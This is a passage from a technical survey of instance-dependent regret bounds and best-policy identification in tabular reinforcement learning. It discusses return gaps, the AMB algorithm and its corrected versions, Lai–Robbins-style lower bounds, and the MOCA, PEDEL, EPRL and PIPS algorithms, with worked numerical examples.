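No policy can lose more than about 0.5 per episode here, so on these figures the old bound is vacuous until about 170 million episodes and the new one until about 220,000. The sharper bound of Chen and colleagues has the same weakness as the old one because it also divides by ordinary gaps.

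Even with the return gap, a region the best policy never visits can add a lot to the bound. If the first state had a third action that lost only 0.001, the best action in each state it leads to would still add 4,000. Learning to avoid that region takes many episodes because its return is so close to the best.

The full theorem also has a burn-in term of order $S^2AH^3$, which is about 8 million in the example. Both bounds contain a term of this size, so including it removes most of the 500-fold improvement.

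### A higher threshold after a large mistake

The improvement comes from the clipping step, in which the proof ignores surpluses too small to have caused a mistake. Simchowitz and Jamieson used the same minimum threshold everywhere, $\Delta_{\min}/2H$, which is 0.000125 in the example.

Dann and colleagues show that the threshold may differ from pair to pair, as long as the thresholds summed from the first mistake to the end of the episode are on average at most half the episode's loss. It works to give each pair $1/2H$ times the average loss of the episodes that reach it after a mistake. Every such episode in the region loses at least 0.5, so the threshold there is at least 0.0625, which is 500 times the old one. Since surpluses shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, they fall below it after 1/250,000 as many visits. The proof can ignore surpluses before the first mistake because the learner has lost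 nothing by then.

A second change removes the extra factor of $H$ for wrong actions. With the new thresholds, the loss in an episode is at most twice the average sum of the clipped surpluses. The loss is also the average sum of the gaps, so subtracting half of it from both sides gives

$$\tfrac12\big(V^*_1-V^\pi_1\big)\;\le\;2\,\mathbb E^\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\text{clipped surplus}_h-\tfrac14\Delta_h(s_h,a_h)\Big)\Big].$$

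If a surplus is less than a quarter of its action's gap $\Delta$, its term is negative and the proof can drop it. The older threshold for such an action was $\Delta/4H$.

### What every learner has to pay

The region still adds almost 9,000 to the new bound, and part of that is unavoidable. Suppose we raise the reward of a single pair in the region by slightly more than 0.5. The best policy now goes through that pair, but nothing on the original best path has changed. A learner that stays on the original path never sees the change and loses reward in every later episode. To do well on both the original problem and the changed one, it has to visit the pair often enough to rule out the higher reward. If the reward noise is Gaussian with variance 1/2, this takes about $\log K/0.5^2=4\log K$ visits.

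Dann and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound for problems with deterministic transitions and a total reward of at most 1. Any learner that does reasonably well on every problem eventually has regret of at least

$$\log K\sum_{(s,a)}\frac{1}{H\,\big(v^*-v_{s,a}\big)},$$

where $v^*$ is the best policy's total reward, $v_{s,a}$ is the most a policy can earn if it passes through the pair, and the sum covers the pairs that no best policy visits. In the example this is about $560\log K$, a sixteenth of the upper bound. The difference is a factor of $H^2$. So the number of pairs in a bad region does matter, but the price of each depends on the 0.5 the learner loses by going there. The gaps of 0.001 inside the region have almost no effect.

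If the best policies together visit every state, ordinary gaps are the right measure. In this case, Dann and colleagues prove a lower bound of $\log K$ times the sum of the inverse gaps. They expect such problems to be unusual in practice, because some states can usually be reached only through an egregious error.

### Several best policies

When transitions are deterministic and there is only one best policy, StrongEuler's gap terms match this lower bound up to the factor of $H^2$. With several best policies they may not, because the algorithm itself explores too much, and a better proof would not change that.

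The counterexample has six steps, split into two halves. In each half the learner can take a special route or one of $n$ ordinary routes, and the special route earns $\varepsilon$ more. The learner cannot take both special routes. The best policies take one special route and an ordinary route in the other half, so there are $2n$ of them. The only mistake is to take ordinary routes in both halves. The learner has just one transition to rule out, which it can do with regret of order $\log K/\varepsilon$.

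Optimistic learners keep making this mistake. After $N$ visits, a special route has a bonus of about $1/\sqrt N$. If the $n$ ordinary routes receive $N$ visits in total, the least visited one has a bonus about $\sqrt n$ times as large. This larger bonus outweighs $\varepsilon$ until the learner has tried every ordinary route about $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ times. Until then, ordinary routes look better in both halves, and the learner combines them in at least half of the episodes.

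The regret is therefore of order $n\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$. With 2,500 ordinary routes, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 750,000, ignoring constants. A learner whose regret grows as $\log K/\varepsilon$ would have a regret of about 1,800 after $K=10^8$ episodes. The optimistic learner spends its effort comparing routes that are all equally good.

This example needs no random transitions, unlike the two-step example of Simchowitz and Jamieson. Dann and colleagues conjecture that a learner could avoid the smallest-gap term by keeping optimistic estimates for the total reward of each policy instead of for every state and action.

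### Adaptive multi-step bootstrapping

*Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (Xu, Ma and Du, 2021) proposes a different remedy, AMB, a form of Q-learning that keeps an upper and a lower estimate of $Q^*$ for every state-action pair. If one action's upper estimate falls below another's lower estimate in the same state, AMB permanently discards the first action. A state with only one action left is "decided", and AMB always plays that action there. In an undecided state, it takes the remaining action with the widest interval between its two estimates.

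After the learner takes action $a$ in an undecided state $s$ at step $h$, let $h'$ be the next step at which it reaches an undecided state. The update for the upper estimate is

$$\overline Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_n)\,\overline Q_h(s,a)+\alpha_n\Big(\sum_{i=h}^{h'-1}r_i+\overline V_{h'}(s_{h'})+b_n\Big),$$

where $n$ counts the visits to the pair, the step size $\alpha_n$ is $(H+1)/(H+n)$, and the bonus $b_n$ is of order $\sqrt{H^3\log(SAK/\delta)/n}$. The lower estimate uses $\underline V$ and subtracts the bonus. If no undecided state follows, the update uses the rewards to the end of the episode. Ordinary Q-learning always uses one reward and then the estimate for the very next state.

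Between $h$ and $h'$ the learner plays actions it knows to be best, so the rewards it collects directly sample the value of those steps, which need no optimistic estimates of their own. In the two-step example, an optimistic learner has to shrink the bonus of every state in a group of $m$. AMB first finds the best action in each of those states, which takes few visits to each because their gaps are at least 1/2. It then compares the two starting actions by their total rewards, as in a two-armed bandit. The regret from a small starting gap $\varepsilon$ falls from about $m/\varepsilon$ to $1/\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms.

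The rule for choosing actions also matters. A learner that always takes the action with the highest upper estimate may never try the others often enough to discard them. Choosing at random among the actions not yet discarded can make regret grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

Xu and colleagues state a regret bound of order

$$\Big(\sum_{\Delta_h(s,a)>0}\frac1{\Delta_h(s,a)}+\frac{|Z_{\mathrm{mul}}|}{\Delta_{\min}}+SA\Big)\,\mathrm{poly}(H)\log K,$$

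where $Z_{\mathrm{mul}}$ is the set of best actions in states that have more than one. If every state has a unique best action, the smallest-gap term vanishes. A state with two equally good actions stays undecided forever, because AMB can never discard either of them, so its value estimate always includes a bonus.

### Why ties cost something

Some term of this kind is necessary. A binary tree with 1,024 leaves and two actions at each leaf has 2,048 leaf actions. If one of them has an average reward of $1/2+\gamma$ and the others have $1/2$, finding the best one is a bandit problem with 2,048 arms, and its regret is of order $2{,}047\log K/\gamma$.

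The ordinary gaps don't reflect this. Only eleven actions have a positive gap: the ten wrong turns off the path to the good leaf and the other action at that leaf. Everywhere else the two actions are equally good, so the sum of inverse gaps is $11/\gamma$. Xu and colleagues use a tree of this type to prove that no algorithm can have regret proportional to the sum of inverse gaps on every problem. Such a bound is possible in a contextual bandit, because the learner doesn't choose which state it visits.

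Return gaps handle this tree correctly. A state-action pair off the good path has a return gap of $\gamma/H$, because the learner can reach it only after a suboptimal action, so it adds $H/\gamma$ to the bound even though its own gap is zero. Ordinary gaps overestimate the regret from a clearly bad region and underestimate the regret from a large region that is slightly worse than the best path.

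AMB and return gaps solve different problems. AMB's bound still adds the inverse of every ordinary gap, so the region in the opening example contributes almost a million. Dann and colleagues think their analysis would carry over to AMB.

### Errors in AMB and two repairs

In October 2025, a paper on Q-learning by Zhang and colleagues reported two errors in AMB. One is in the algorithm, which caps the upper estimate at $H$ and keeps the lower estimate from going below 0 as part of the update. The proof needs each estimate to be a weighted average of past value estimates and bonuses, but capping breaks this relation.

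The other error is in the proof. The update combines the rewards up to the next undecided state with the value of that state, and the proof bounds the error of each part separately. The step at which the learner reaches an undecided state is random, but the proof doesn't account for this, so it compares each part with the wrong average. The concentration inequality then doesn't apply, and there is no guarantee that the true value lies between the two estimates, as the regret bound requires.

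The repaired version, Refined AMB, applies the caps to the estimates of $V$ instead of $Q$. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two parts together are an unbiased estimate of $Q^*$ and bound their combined error, which also halves the bonus. The corrected bound keeps both gap terms from the original, the sum of the inverse gaps and the term for tied best actions, and multiplies each by $H^5\log(SAT)$.

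They also tried a simpler repair, ULCB-Hoeffding, which drops the multi-step update and keeps the two estimates and the widest-interval rule.

Zhang and colleagues also improve the $H^6SA/\Delta_{\min}$ bound for ordinary optimistic Q-learning, known as UCB-Hoeffding. They separate the wrong actions, which the learner takes only about $\log T$ times, from the best actions, which it may take without limit. For a wrong action with gap $\Delta$ that the learner takes $N$ times, they show that

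$$\Delta N\;\le\;16\sqrt{H^3N\log(2SAT/p)}+H+\text{errors from later steps},$$

where $p$ is the failure probability. The left side grows faster with $N$ than the square root does, so the action's own bonuses add at most about $H^3\log(2SAT/p)/\Delta$ to the regret. An induction from the last step back to the first takes care of the later errors. The resulting bound has the same first term as Refined AMB's. Its smallest-gap term covers all best actions, but it uses the smallest gap at each step separately and counts only the best actions at later steps. ULCB-Hoeffding satisfies the same bound.

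Suppose that in the running example one wrong action has a gap of 0.0001, the other 49 have gaps of 0.5, and every state has a unique best action at each step. Without constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Bound | Small gap at step 1 | Small gap at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier bound for UCB-Hoeffding | 3.1 billion | 3.1 billion |
| New bound for UCB-Hoeffding | 230 million | 32 million |
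| Refined AMB | 32 million | 32 million |

If all gaps are 0.5, the old and new bounds for UCB-Hoeffding are about the same. Even a regret bound of 32 million is far too high, since choosing an action with a gap of 0.0001 would take over 300 billion episodes to accumulate that much regret.

Zhang and colleagues compared the four algorithms on randomly generated problems of four sizes, from 3 states, 3 actions and 2 steps to 15 states, 10 actions and 10 steps. They ran each algorithm ten times per problem, for 20 million episodes on the largest, and replaced the logarithm in the bonuses with 1. UCB-Hoeffding had the lowest regret at every size. Refined AMB and ULCB-Hoeffding did about equally well, and both beat the original AMB. For all but the original AMB, regret divided by $\log K$ levelled off, as the theory predicts.

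The ranking is the reverse of what the bounds suggest. Random rewards almost never produce exact ties, so on these problems the bound for Refined AMB has no smallest-gap term, while the bound for UCB-Hoeffding does. Refined AMB probably does worse because its widest-interval rule makes the learner keep trying unpromising actions until it can discard them, whereas an optimistic learner moves on as soon as another action looks better. The test covers only one random problem per size, and none was designed to make an optimistic learner over-explore.

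### Leaving bad regions early

Dann and colleagues tested whether small gaps that a learner meets only after a large mistake slow learning in practice. They ran UCBVI for 500,000 episodes on a deterministic three-step problem. After a wrong first action, the learner chose between two outcomes that differ by $\varepsilon$, which ranged from 0.0014 to 0.36 across runs. A bound proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ changes by a factor of 256 over this range. In the smallest version of the problem, the measured regret showed no obvious dependence on $\varepsilon$ when the best policy was ahead by 0.5. In a version with 251 first actions, UCBVI did better than even the return-gap bound suggests.

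This helps explain how an algorithm can do well in a problem with a huge number of states. If most of them can be reached only through clear mistakes, the learner needs to find out that going there is a mistake, but not how to act there.

The guarantees still require more exploration than a practical algorithm might do. In the opening example, the region has 1,000 state-action pairs at the last step, and an episode reaches only one of them. Over a million episodes, checking each pair $4\log K$ times takes about 55,000 episodes and loses about 28,000 in reward. A learner that stops exploring the region after 100 poor episodes loses about 50. It would miss a large reward in one of the unexplored pairs, so no guarantee that covers every problem can apply to it. But it does far better on the many problems that have no such reward.

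## Lower bounds for a single problem, and algorithms that match them

An extreme case of a learner that stops exploring early is one that always takes the first action. This learner has zero regret on a problem where the first action is best in every state. A lower bound that holds for every learner on one fixed problem must therefore be zero. The worst-case lower bound avoids this difficulty because its hard problem may depend on the learner.

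The remedy is to consider only learners that do reasonably well on all problems. Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2021), in *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*, call a learner $\alpha$-uniformly good if its expected regret on every problem $M$ is at most $c(M)K^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is below 1 and the constant $c(M)$ may depend on the problem. UCBVI meets this condition with $\alpha=1/2$. StrongEuler meets it for every positive $\alpha$, because $\log K$ grows more slowly than any positive power of $K$. The learner that always takes the first action fails because its regret grows linearly in $K$ on other problems.

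### The Lai–Robbins bound

Lai and Robbins proved the first bound of this kind in 1985, for bandits. The proof compares the learner's behaviour on the actual problem with its behaviour on a slightly altered problem in which another arm is best. Theorists call this a change of measure because altering the problem changes the probabilities of the possible records of the run.

In the two-armed bandit with Gaussian noise of variance 1/2, arm 2 is worse than arm 1 by $\Delta$. The altered problem $M'$ keeps arm 1 the same and raises the mean of arm 2 by $\Delta+x$, so arm 2 is now better by a small amount $x$.

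The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence one observation gives against the altered problem. It is the average of $\log\big(p(r)/p'(r)\big)$, where $p$ and $p'$ are the probability densities of the reward $r$ in the two problems and $r$ comes from the actual one. For two Gaussians with variance 1/2 and means that differ by $d$, it equals $d^2$. A pull of arm 1 gives no evidence, and a pull of arm 2 gives $(\Delta+x)^2$ on average. A standard inequality then says that for any event $E$ that depends on the run,

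$$\mathbb E_M[N_2]\,(\Delta+x)^2\;\ge\;P_M(E)\log\frac{1}{P_{M'}(E)}-\log 2,$$

where $N_2$ is the number of pulls of arm 2. If an event is almost certain in one problem and very unlikely in the other, the learner must have collected a lot of evidence.

Let $E$ be the event that the learner pulls arm 2 fewer than $K/2$ times.

- In the actual problem, the learner loses at least $\Delta K/2$ whenever $E$ fails. Its expected regret is at most $cK^\alpha$, so $E$ fails with probability at most $2cK^{\alpha-1}/\Delta$, which goes to zero.
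- In the altered problem, the learner loses at least $xK/2$ whenever $E$ happens. So $E$ has probability at most $2c'K^{\alpha-1}/x$.

The right-hand side of the inequality is therefore about $(1-\alpha)\log K$. Letting $K$ grow and then taking $x$ and $\alpha$ to zero shows that the learner must pull arm 2 at least $\log K/\Delta^2$ times. Its regret is then at least $\log K/\Delta$, which is the gap-dependent rate from the start of the report.

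A rough calculation gives the same result. Ignoring arm 2 in the altered problem adds regret proportional to $K$, so a good learner can make that mistake with probability only about $1/K$. But after $N$ pulls of arm 2, unlucky rewards make it look as bad as it is in the actual problem with probability about $e^{-N\Delta^2}$. The learner therefore has to keep pulling arm 2 until that probability falls to $1/K$, which takes about $\log K/\Delta^2$ pulls.

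With more arms, each worse arm has its own altered problem, in which only that arm changes. Pulling the other arms gives no evidence about that arm, so the lower bounds add up to $\log K\sum_a 1/\Delta_a$.

### From arms to visit counts

In an MDP, the altered problem can differ in rewards or transition probabilities at any number of states, and the learner has to travel to a state before it can learn about it. Let $\eta_h(s,a)\log K$ be the number of times the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Tirinzoni and colleagues prove that expected regret divided by $\log K$ is eventually at least the solution of

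$$\min_{\eta\ge0}\;\sum_{h,s,a}\eta_h(s,a)\,\Delta_h(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{h,s,a}\eta_h(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}_{h,s,a}(M,M')\ge 1\quad\text{for every alternative }M',$$

$$\sum_a\eta_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,\eta_{h-1}(s',a')\quad\text{for }h>1.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_{h,s,a}$ adds the divergence of the rewards to that of the next states. The objective is the regret, written as gaps times visits. The evidence constraint comes from the same change of measure as before, with $1-\alpha$ in place of 1 for an $\alpha$-uniformly good learner. The last line, the dynamics constraint, says that visits to a state have to come from somewhere. (At step 1, the learner can only be in a start state.)

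An alternative is a problem that shares no best policy with $M$ but looks the same to a learner that plays only best policies. The learner can detect any difference that shows up under the best policies without extra regret, because it takes the best actions in almost every episode anyway. The theorem assumes that all best policies visit each state equally often. It does not need Burnetas and Katehakis's assumption that every policy reaches every state, because a uniformly good learner's visits must eventually match those of the best policies.

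The dynamics constraint can make the solution much larger. In the binary tree from the previous section, with 1,024 leaves and two actions at each, one leaf action is better than the rest by $\gamma$, and only eleven actions have a positive gap. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the solution without the constraint is $22/\gamma$, twice the sum of the inverse gaps. Most leaf actions have a gap of zero, so the optimization can assign visits to them without adding regret. With the constraint, each such visit has to include a wrong turn that loses $\gamma$, and the solution is at least $4{,}094/\gamma$.

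The sum of inverse gaps can also be far larger than the lower bound. In a tree with seven states and two actions per state, with a reward of 0.5 in the right half and 0.0001 in the left, the sum is at least 20,000. The lower bound is at most 336 however small the left reward is, because the learner only has to establish that the left half cannot be worth 0.5.

The sum has the right form if the best policies reach every state at every step, as Dann and colleagues also found. Tirinzoni and colleagues show that this holds even when some states have several best actions.

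Tirinzoni and colleagues also prove that UCBVI has regret of order $H^4SA\log K/\Gamma_{\min}$, which confirms that small gaps in the left half do no harm. The policy gap $\Gamma(\pi)$ is the expected loss per episode from playing $\pi$, and $\Gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest positive policy gap. In the seven-state tree, $\Gamma_{\min}$ is almost 0.5. In a problem with random transitions, however, it can be much smaller than any action gap, because a mistake in a state that the best policy rarely visits reduces the expected reward only slightly.

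The lower bound is hard to use as a practical measure of difficulty because it is asymptotic in $K$ and computing it involves a search over all alternatives. This search has a closed-form solution for one group of alternatives and is convex for another, but it is non-convex for the rest. Tirinzoni and colleagues left open how to design an algorithm that attains the bound.

### The same argument for identification

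A learner that only has to name a good policy pays for episodes and not for lost reward. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, consider the task of naming exactly the best policy with a failure probability of at most $\delta$. They assume that the best policy is unique. For the change of measure, let $E$ be the event that the learner names the best policy of $M$. This has probability at least $1-\delta$ in $M$ and at most $\delta$ in any alternative, where that policy is wrong. The expected number of episodes is therefore at least

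$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_M}\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta},\qquad \Gamma_M=\max_{\pi}\;\inf_{M'}\;\mathbb E^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H\mathrm{KL}_{h,s_h,a_h}(M,M')\Big].$$

$\Gamma_M$ is the value of a game in which the learner picks an exploration policy $\pi$ to maximize the evidence collected per episode, and an adversary picks the alternative against which that policy collects the least.

In the two-armed bandit with noise of variance 1/2, suppose the learner pulls arm 1 in a fraction $w$ of the rounds. The adversary does best by moving both means to a common value between them, which leaves evidence of $w(1-w)\Delta^2$ per round. The learner maximizes this with $w=1/2$, so $\Gamma_M=\Delta^2/4$. For a gap of $\Delta=0.2$ and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 212 rounds, half of them on the worse arm. A learner minimizing regret would instead pull the worse arm as rarely as possible.

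### Why low regret slows identification

*Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2022) shows that this difference can be arbitrarily large in an MDP. Its example has two steps and three states. In the start state $s_0$, action $a_1$ earns 1 and usually leads to $s_1$, but leads to $s_2$ with a small probability $p$. Action $a_2$ earns nothing and always leads to $s_2$. In $s_1$ and $s_2$, one action earns 0.5 and the other earns slightly more, $0.5 + \Delta_1$ in $s_1$ and $0.5 + \Delta_2$ in $s_2$.

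To identify the best policy, the learner has to find the better action in both $s_1$ and $s_2$. A learner with low regret almost always takes $a_1$, so it reaches $s_2$ about $pK$ times in $K$ episodes and needs about $\log(1/\delta)/(p\Delta_2^2)$ episodes. A learner that ignores regret can take $a_2$ and reach $s_2$ every time. With $p=0.001$, both differences equal to 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, each state needs about 300 visits. The low-regret learner then needs about 300,000 episodes and the other about 600, ignoring constants.

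The low-regret learner does better to wait for $s_2$ to come up by chance. It then loses at most 0.1 in reward on each of 300 visits, or 30 in all, whereas taking $a_2$ 300 times would lose about 300.

The conflict also depends on how exact the answer has to be. The wrong action in $s_2$ lowers the average return by only 0.0001 per episode, so with a tolerance of 0.001 the learner can ignore $s_2$. Wagenmaker and colleagues give a second example in which the best first action leads to the $j$-th of $S$ states with probability about $2^{-j}$, and each state also has its own first action that leads straight to it. Any low-regret learner needs on the order of $S\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ episodes for a tolerance $\varepsilon$, while a number polynomial in $S$ is enough for their own algorithm, so the separation is exponential when $\varepsilon$ is exponentially small in $S$. With 20 states,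 the best first action reaches the last state about once in a million episodes, and a mistake there lowers the average return by less than a millionth per episode. Few applications need that much precision, but the example shows that optimistic algorithms cannot be the best identification method on every problem. The result also applies to AMB, because AMB takes only actions that may still be best.

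### Playing well before being able to prove it

A worst-case regret bound also gives an identification guarantee, because the learner can use it to compute in advance how many episodes are enough. An instance-dependent bound depends on gaps that the learner does not know, so the learner cannot use it to decide when to stop.

Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, construct a problem with many best actions on which a regret-minimizing algorithm soon plays almost perfectly. Its average regret falls below $\varepsilon\delta$ after a number of episodes that depends on $S$ and $A$ only through logarithms. Yet any algorithm that, on every problem, identifies a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability $1-\delta$ needs at least $SA\log(1/4\delta)/(16\varepsilon^2)$ episodes on this one. The learner already has a good policy, but it has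 to check all the other actions before it can guarantee that none is better.

This is another way theory can be pessimistic about practice. Practitioners usually judge a trained policy by the reward it earns, and they rarely need a proof that no better policy exists.

### MOCA and the cost of reaching a state

The algorithm of Wagenmaker and colleagues is MOCA (Monte Carlo action elimination), and its guarantee depends on how easily the learner can reach each state. Let $w^\pi_h(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ takes $a$ in $s$ at step $h$, and $W_h(s)$ the highest probability with which any policy reaches $s$ at that step. The gap-visitation complexity is

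$$\mathcal C(M,\varepsilon)=\sum_{h=1}^H\min_\pi\max_{s,a}\min\Big\{\frac{1}{w^\pi_h(s,a)\Delta_h(s,a)^2},\;\frac{W_h(s)^2}{w^\pi_h(s,a)\,\varepsilon^2}\Big\}+\frac{H^2\,|\mathrm{OPT}(\varepsilon)|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a best action, $\Delta_h(s,a)$ is the smallest positive gap in that state and step. The learner has to try an action about $1/\Delta^2$ times to rule it out, which takes about $1/(w\Delta^2)$ episodes if the exploration policy takes that action with probability $w$ per episode. The maximum is over pairs because one policy gathers data on all of them at once. The other expression in the braces limits the number of episodes spent on states that are hard to reach, where mistakes reduce the expected return only slightly. $\mathrm{OPT}(\varepsilon)$ is the set of combinations of state, action and step for which $W_h(s)\Delta_h(s,a)$ is at most $3\varepsilon$, which makes them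 too close to the best to rule out in few episodes.

In the three-state example with exact identification, the last term is zero. At the first step, a policy that chooses the two actions with equal probability gives $1/(0.5\cdot1^2)=2$. At the second step, the same policy reaches $s_1$ and $s_2$ about equally often, so it takes each of the four actions there with probability about 1/4, which gives $1/(0.25\cdot0.1^2)=400$. The total is 402, which does not depend on the small probability $p$. Multiplying by $H^2\log(1/\delta)$, as in the theorem, gives about 4,800 episodes before other logarithmic factors and smaller terms.

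MOCA works backwards from the last step. To compare actions at step $h$, it takes one of them, follows the policy it has already chosen for the later steps, and records the total reward. It then discards actions that are clearly worse. To reach the states it needs to sample, it runs EULER with an artificial reward that equals 1 at the desired state-action pairs. A low-regret algorithm therefore explores well when it is given a reward designed for exploration.

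In the worst case, $\mathcal C(M,\varepsilon)$ is at most $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$, so the guarantee is within a factor of about $H^2$ of the best worst-case rate. For some families of problems, no algorithm can improve on the gap-visitation complexity by more than factors of $H$. The $\mathrm{OPT}$ term is necessary in the worst case too, according to *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, which constructs a problem that requires about $1/\varepsilon^2$ visits to every near-optimal state-action pair. But Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that MOCA also explores states that no near-optimal policy visits, to learn the best actions there.

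### Eliminating policies instead of actions

PEDEL (policy learning via experiment design) avoids that waste by comparing whole policies. *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2022) introduced it for linear MDPs, which include problems with finitely many states. PEDEL starts with a list of candidate policies. In each round it collects the data that best reduce uncertainty about the values of the remaining candidates, drops the clearly worse ones, and halves its error tolerance.

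For finitely many states, the main part of its bound is

$$H^4\sum_{h=1}^H\min_\rho\max_\pi\sum_{s,a}\frac{w^\pi_h(s,a)^2}{w^\rho_h(s,a)\,\max\{\Gamma(\pi),\varepsilon\}^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the exploration policy, times a factor for $\delta$ and the number of candidates. If the best candidate is unique, the smallest policy gap replaces $\Gamma(\pi)$ for the best policy itself.

PEDEL's bound can be much smaller or much larger than MOCA's. In the earlier four-step example, a bad first action loses 0.5 and leads to a region with 1,110 state-action pairs that differ by only 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.01, all those pairs are in $\mathrm{OPT}(\varepsilon)$, so they contribute at least 11 million to MOCA's measure, even without the factor $H^2$. In a deterministic problem, PEDEL's bound adds up the inverse square of the loss from going through each pair. Each pair in the region contributes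 4 and each of the four pairs on the best path contributes 10,000, for a total of about 44,000 before powers of $H$ and logarithms.

On the three-state example, MOCA has the smaller bound instead. A policy that is wrong only in $s_2$ has a policy gap of 0.0001. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of $w^\pi(s,a)^2/w^\rho(s,a)$ is at least 1 for any exploration policy $\rho$. For exact identification, each step therefore adds at least 100 million to PEDEL's bound, while MOCA's total is 402. PEDEL estimates the full value of each policy, even though two policies that differ only in $s_2$ earn the same everywhere else. Kone and Jamieson note that Narang and colleagues improved on this in 2024 by estimating differences from a reference policy.

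The larger obstacle is computation. To cover every possibility, PEDEL has to list all deterministic policies, and the running example has $2^{50}$ of them.

### Problems without random transitions

*Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (2022) presents EPRL, an elimination algorithm that is given the transitions and learns only the rewards. It can discard every action in a state, which means no optimal policy visits that state. EPRL stops when each state has at most one action left, or earlier if its estimates are accurate enough. Kone and Jamieson report that its sample complexity is within a factor of about $H^2$ of the lower bound for deterministic problems. PEDEL also matches that lower bound up to powers of $H$ and logarithms, without assuming that the problem is deterministic.

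*Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* analyses BPI-UCRL, an optimistic algorithm that explores like UCBVI and stops when its upper and lower estimates of the best value differ by at most $\varepsilon$. If the learner knows that transitions are deterministic, BPI-UCRL's bound is at most about $H^3$ times the lower bound. With random transitions, each pair's term in the bound is divided by the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches that pair. In the three-state example that probability is $p$, so the bound again includes the factor of 1,000.

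### PIPS

PIPS (policy identification via posterior sampling), the algorithm of Kone and Jamieson, plays the game that defines $\Gamma_M$ directly. It keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over possible problems given the data so far. In each episode it does the following:

1. It computes the best policy for the average of the data.
2. It draws problems from a widened version of the posterior until it finds one, the challenger, in which that policy is not best.
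3. It sets an artificial reward equal to the KL divergence between the estimated problem and the challenger, and moves its exploration policy a little towards earning more of it.
4. It plays one episode, usually with the exploration policy. Occasionally it aims for a random state-action pair instead, so that it doesn't miss any.

The learner thus explores where data would best separate the two problems. It stops when a long enough series of draws produces no challenger.

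As $\delta$ goes to zero, the expected number of episodes is $\log(1/\delta)/\Gamma_M$ plus terms that grow more slowly. This matches the lower bound including the constant, a match that MOCA, PEDEL and EPRL do not achieve. Each draw and the planning for it take on the order of $S^2AH$ operations, about 1,000 in the running example.

| Method | Problems covered | Guarantee | Regime | Computing cost |
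|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOCA | Finite states | $H^2\,\mathcal C(M,\varepsilon)\log(1/\delta)$ plus smaller terms | Any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but smaller terms grow like $\log^3(1/\delta)$ | Polynomial in $S$, $A$, $H$ |
| PEDEL | Linear MDPs | Depends on policy gaps; near-optimal for deterministic problems | Any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if the learner can explore every feature direction | Lists up to $A^{SH}$ policies |
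| EPRL | Known deterministic transitions | Within about $H^2$ of the lower bound | Any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ | Polynomial in $S$, $A$, $H$ |
| PIPS | Finite states, unique best policy | Matches the lower bound exactly | $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta\to0$ | $S^2AH$ per draw |

The weakness of PIPS is that its guarantee has not been shown to be tight for moderate $\delta$. At a 5% chance of failure, $\log(1/\delta)$ is only about 3, and the theorem does not explicitly give the remaining terms' dependence on $S$, $A$ and $H$. Kone and Jamieson list tight guarantees for moderate $\delta$ as an open problem.

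PIPS was also tested on three small problems: a version of the second example of Wagenmaker and colleagues, a combination lock, and RiverSwim, a chain in which the large reward lies upstream. It was compared with an optimistic identification algorithm and two algorithms that explore by sampling from a posterior, based on how often each identified the best policy after a given number of episodes. PIPS had its largest advantage on the problem designed to be hard for low-regret learners, where the other algorithms rarely visit some states. The test did not include MOCA or PEDEL, and no algorithm used a stopping rule.

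### The price of instance-optimality

An algorithm is instance-optimal if its regret on each problem is as low as that of any learner that does well on all problems. Graves and Lai showed in 1997 that, for a general class of decision problems, the best achievable regret is a constant times $\log K$, where the constant is the solution to an optimization problem like the one for MDPs above. A learner that knew the problem could compute the ideal visit counts and follow them. In practice, the learner first has to estimate those counts, and the constant does not include the regret incurred in doing so.

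Wagenmaker and Foster (2023) point out in *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making* that the best earlier general regret bound was the ideal constant times $\log K$, plus a term that grows slightly more slowly but is multiplied by a power of the number of policies. In the running example, even if the second term were only the number of policies and the ideal constant were 1,000, the first term would not be the larger one until $\log K$ exceeded a trillion, when $K$ would have almost 500 billion digits.

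Part of the extra regret is unavoidable. In one example, the learner chooses among $A$ ordinary arms, one of which is better than the others by $\Delta$, and $N$ informative arms that never give any reward. Pulling one of the informative arms identifies the best ordinary arm about nine times out of ten, while pulling any of the others identifies an ordinary arm at random. A learner that knew which informative arm was reliable would need to pull it only a few times, so the ideal constant is small and depends on neither $A$ nor $\Delta$. But the learner may have to try all $N$ informative arms to find the reliable one.

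With 100 ordinary arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million informative arms, the instance-optimal learner loses about 600,000 in reward during its search. A learner that ignores the informative arms has regret of about $A\log K/\Delta$, or 14,000 after a million rounds. The instance-optimal learner has lower regret only after about $10^{260}$ rounds.

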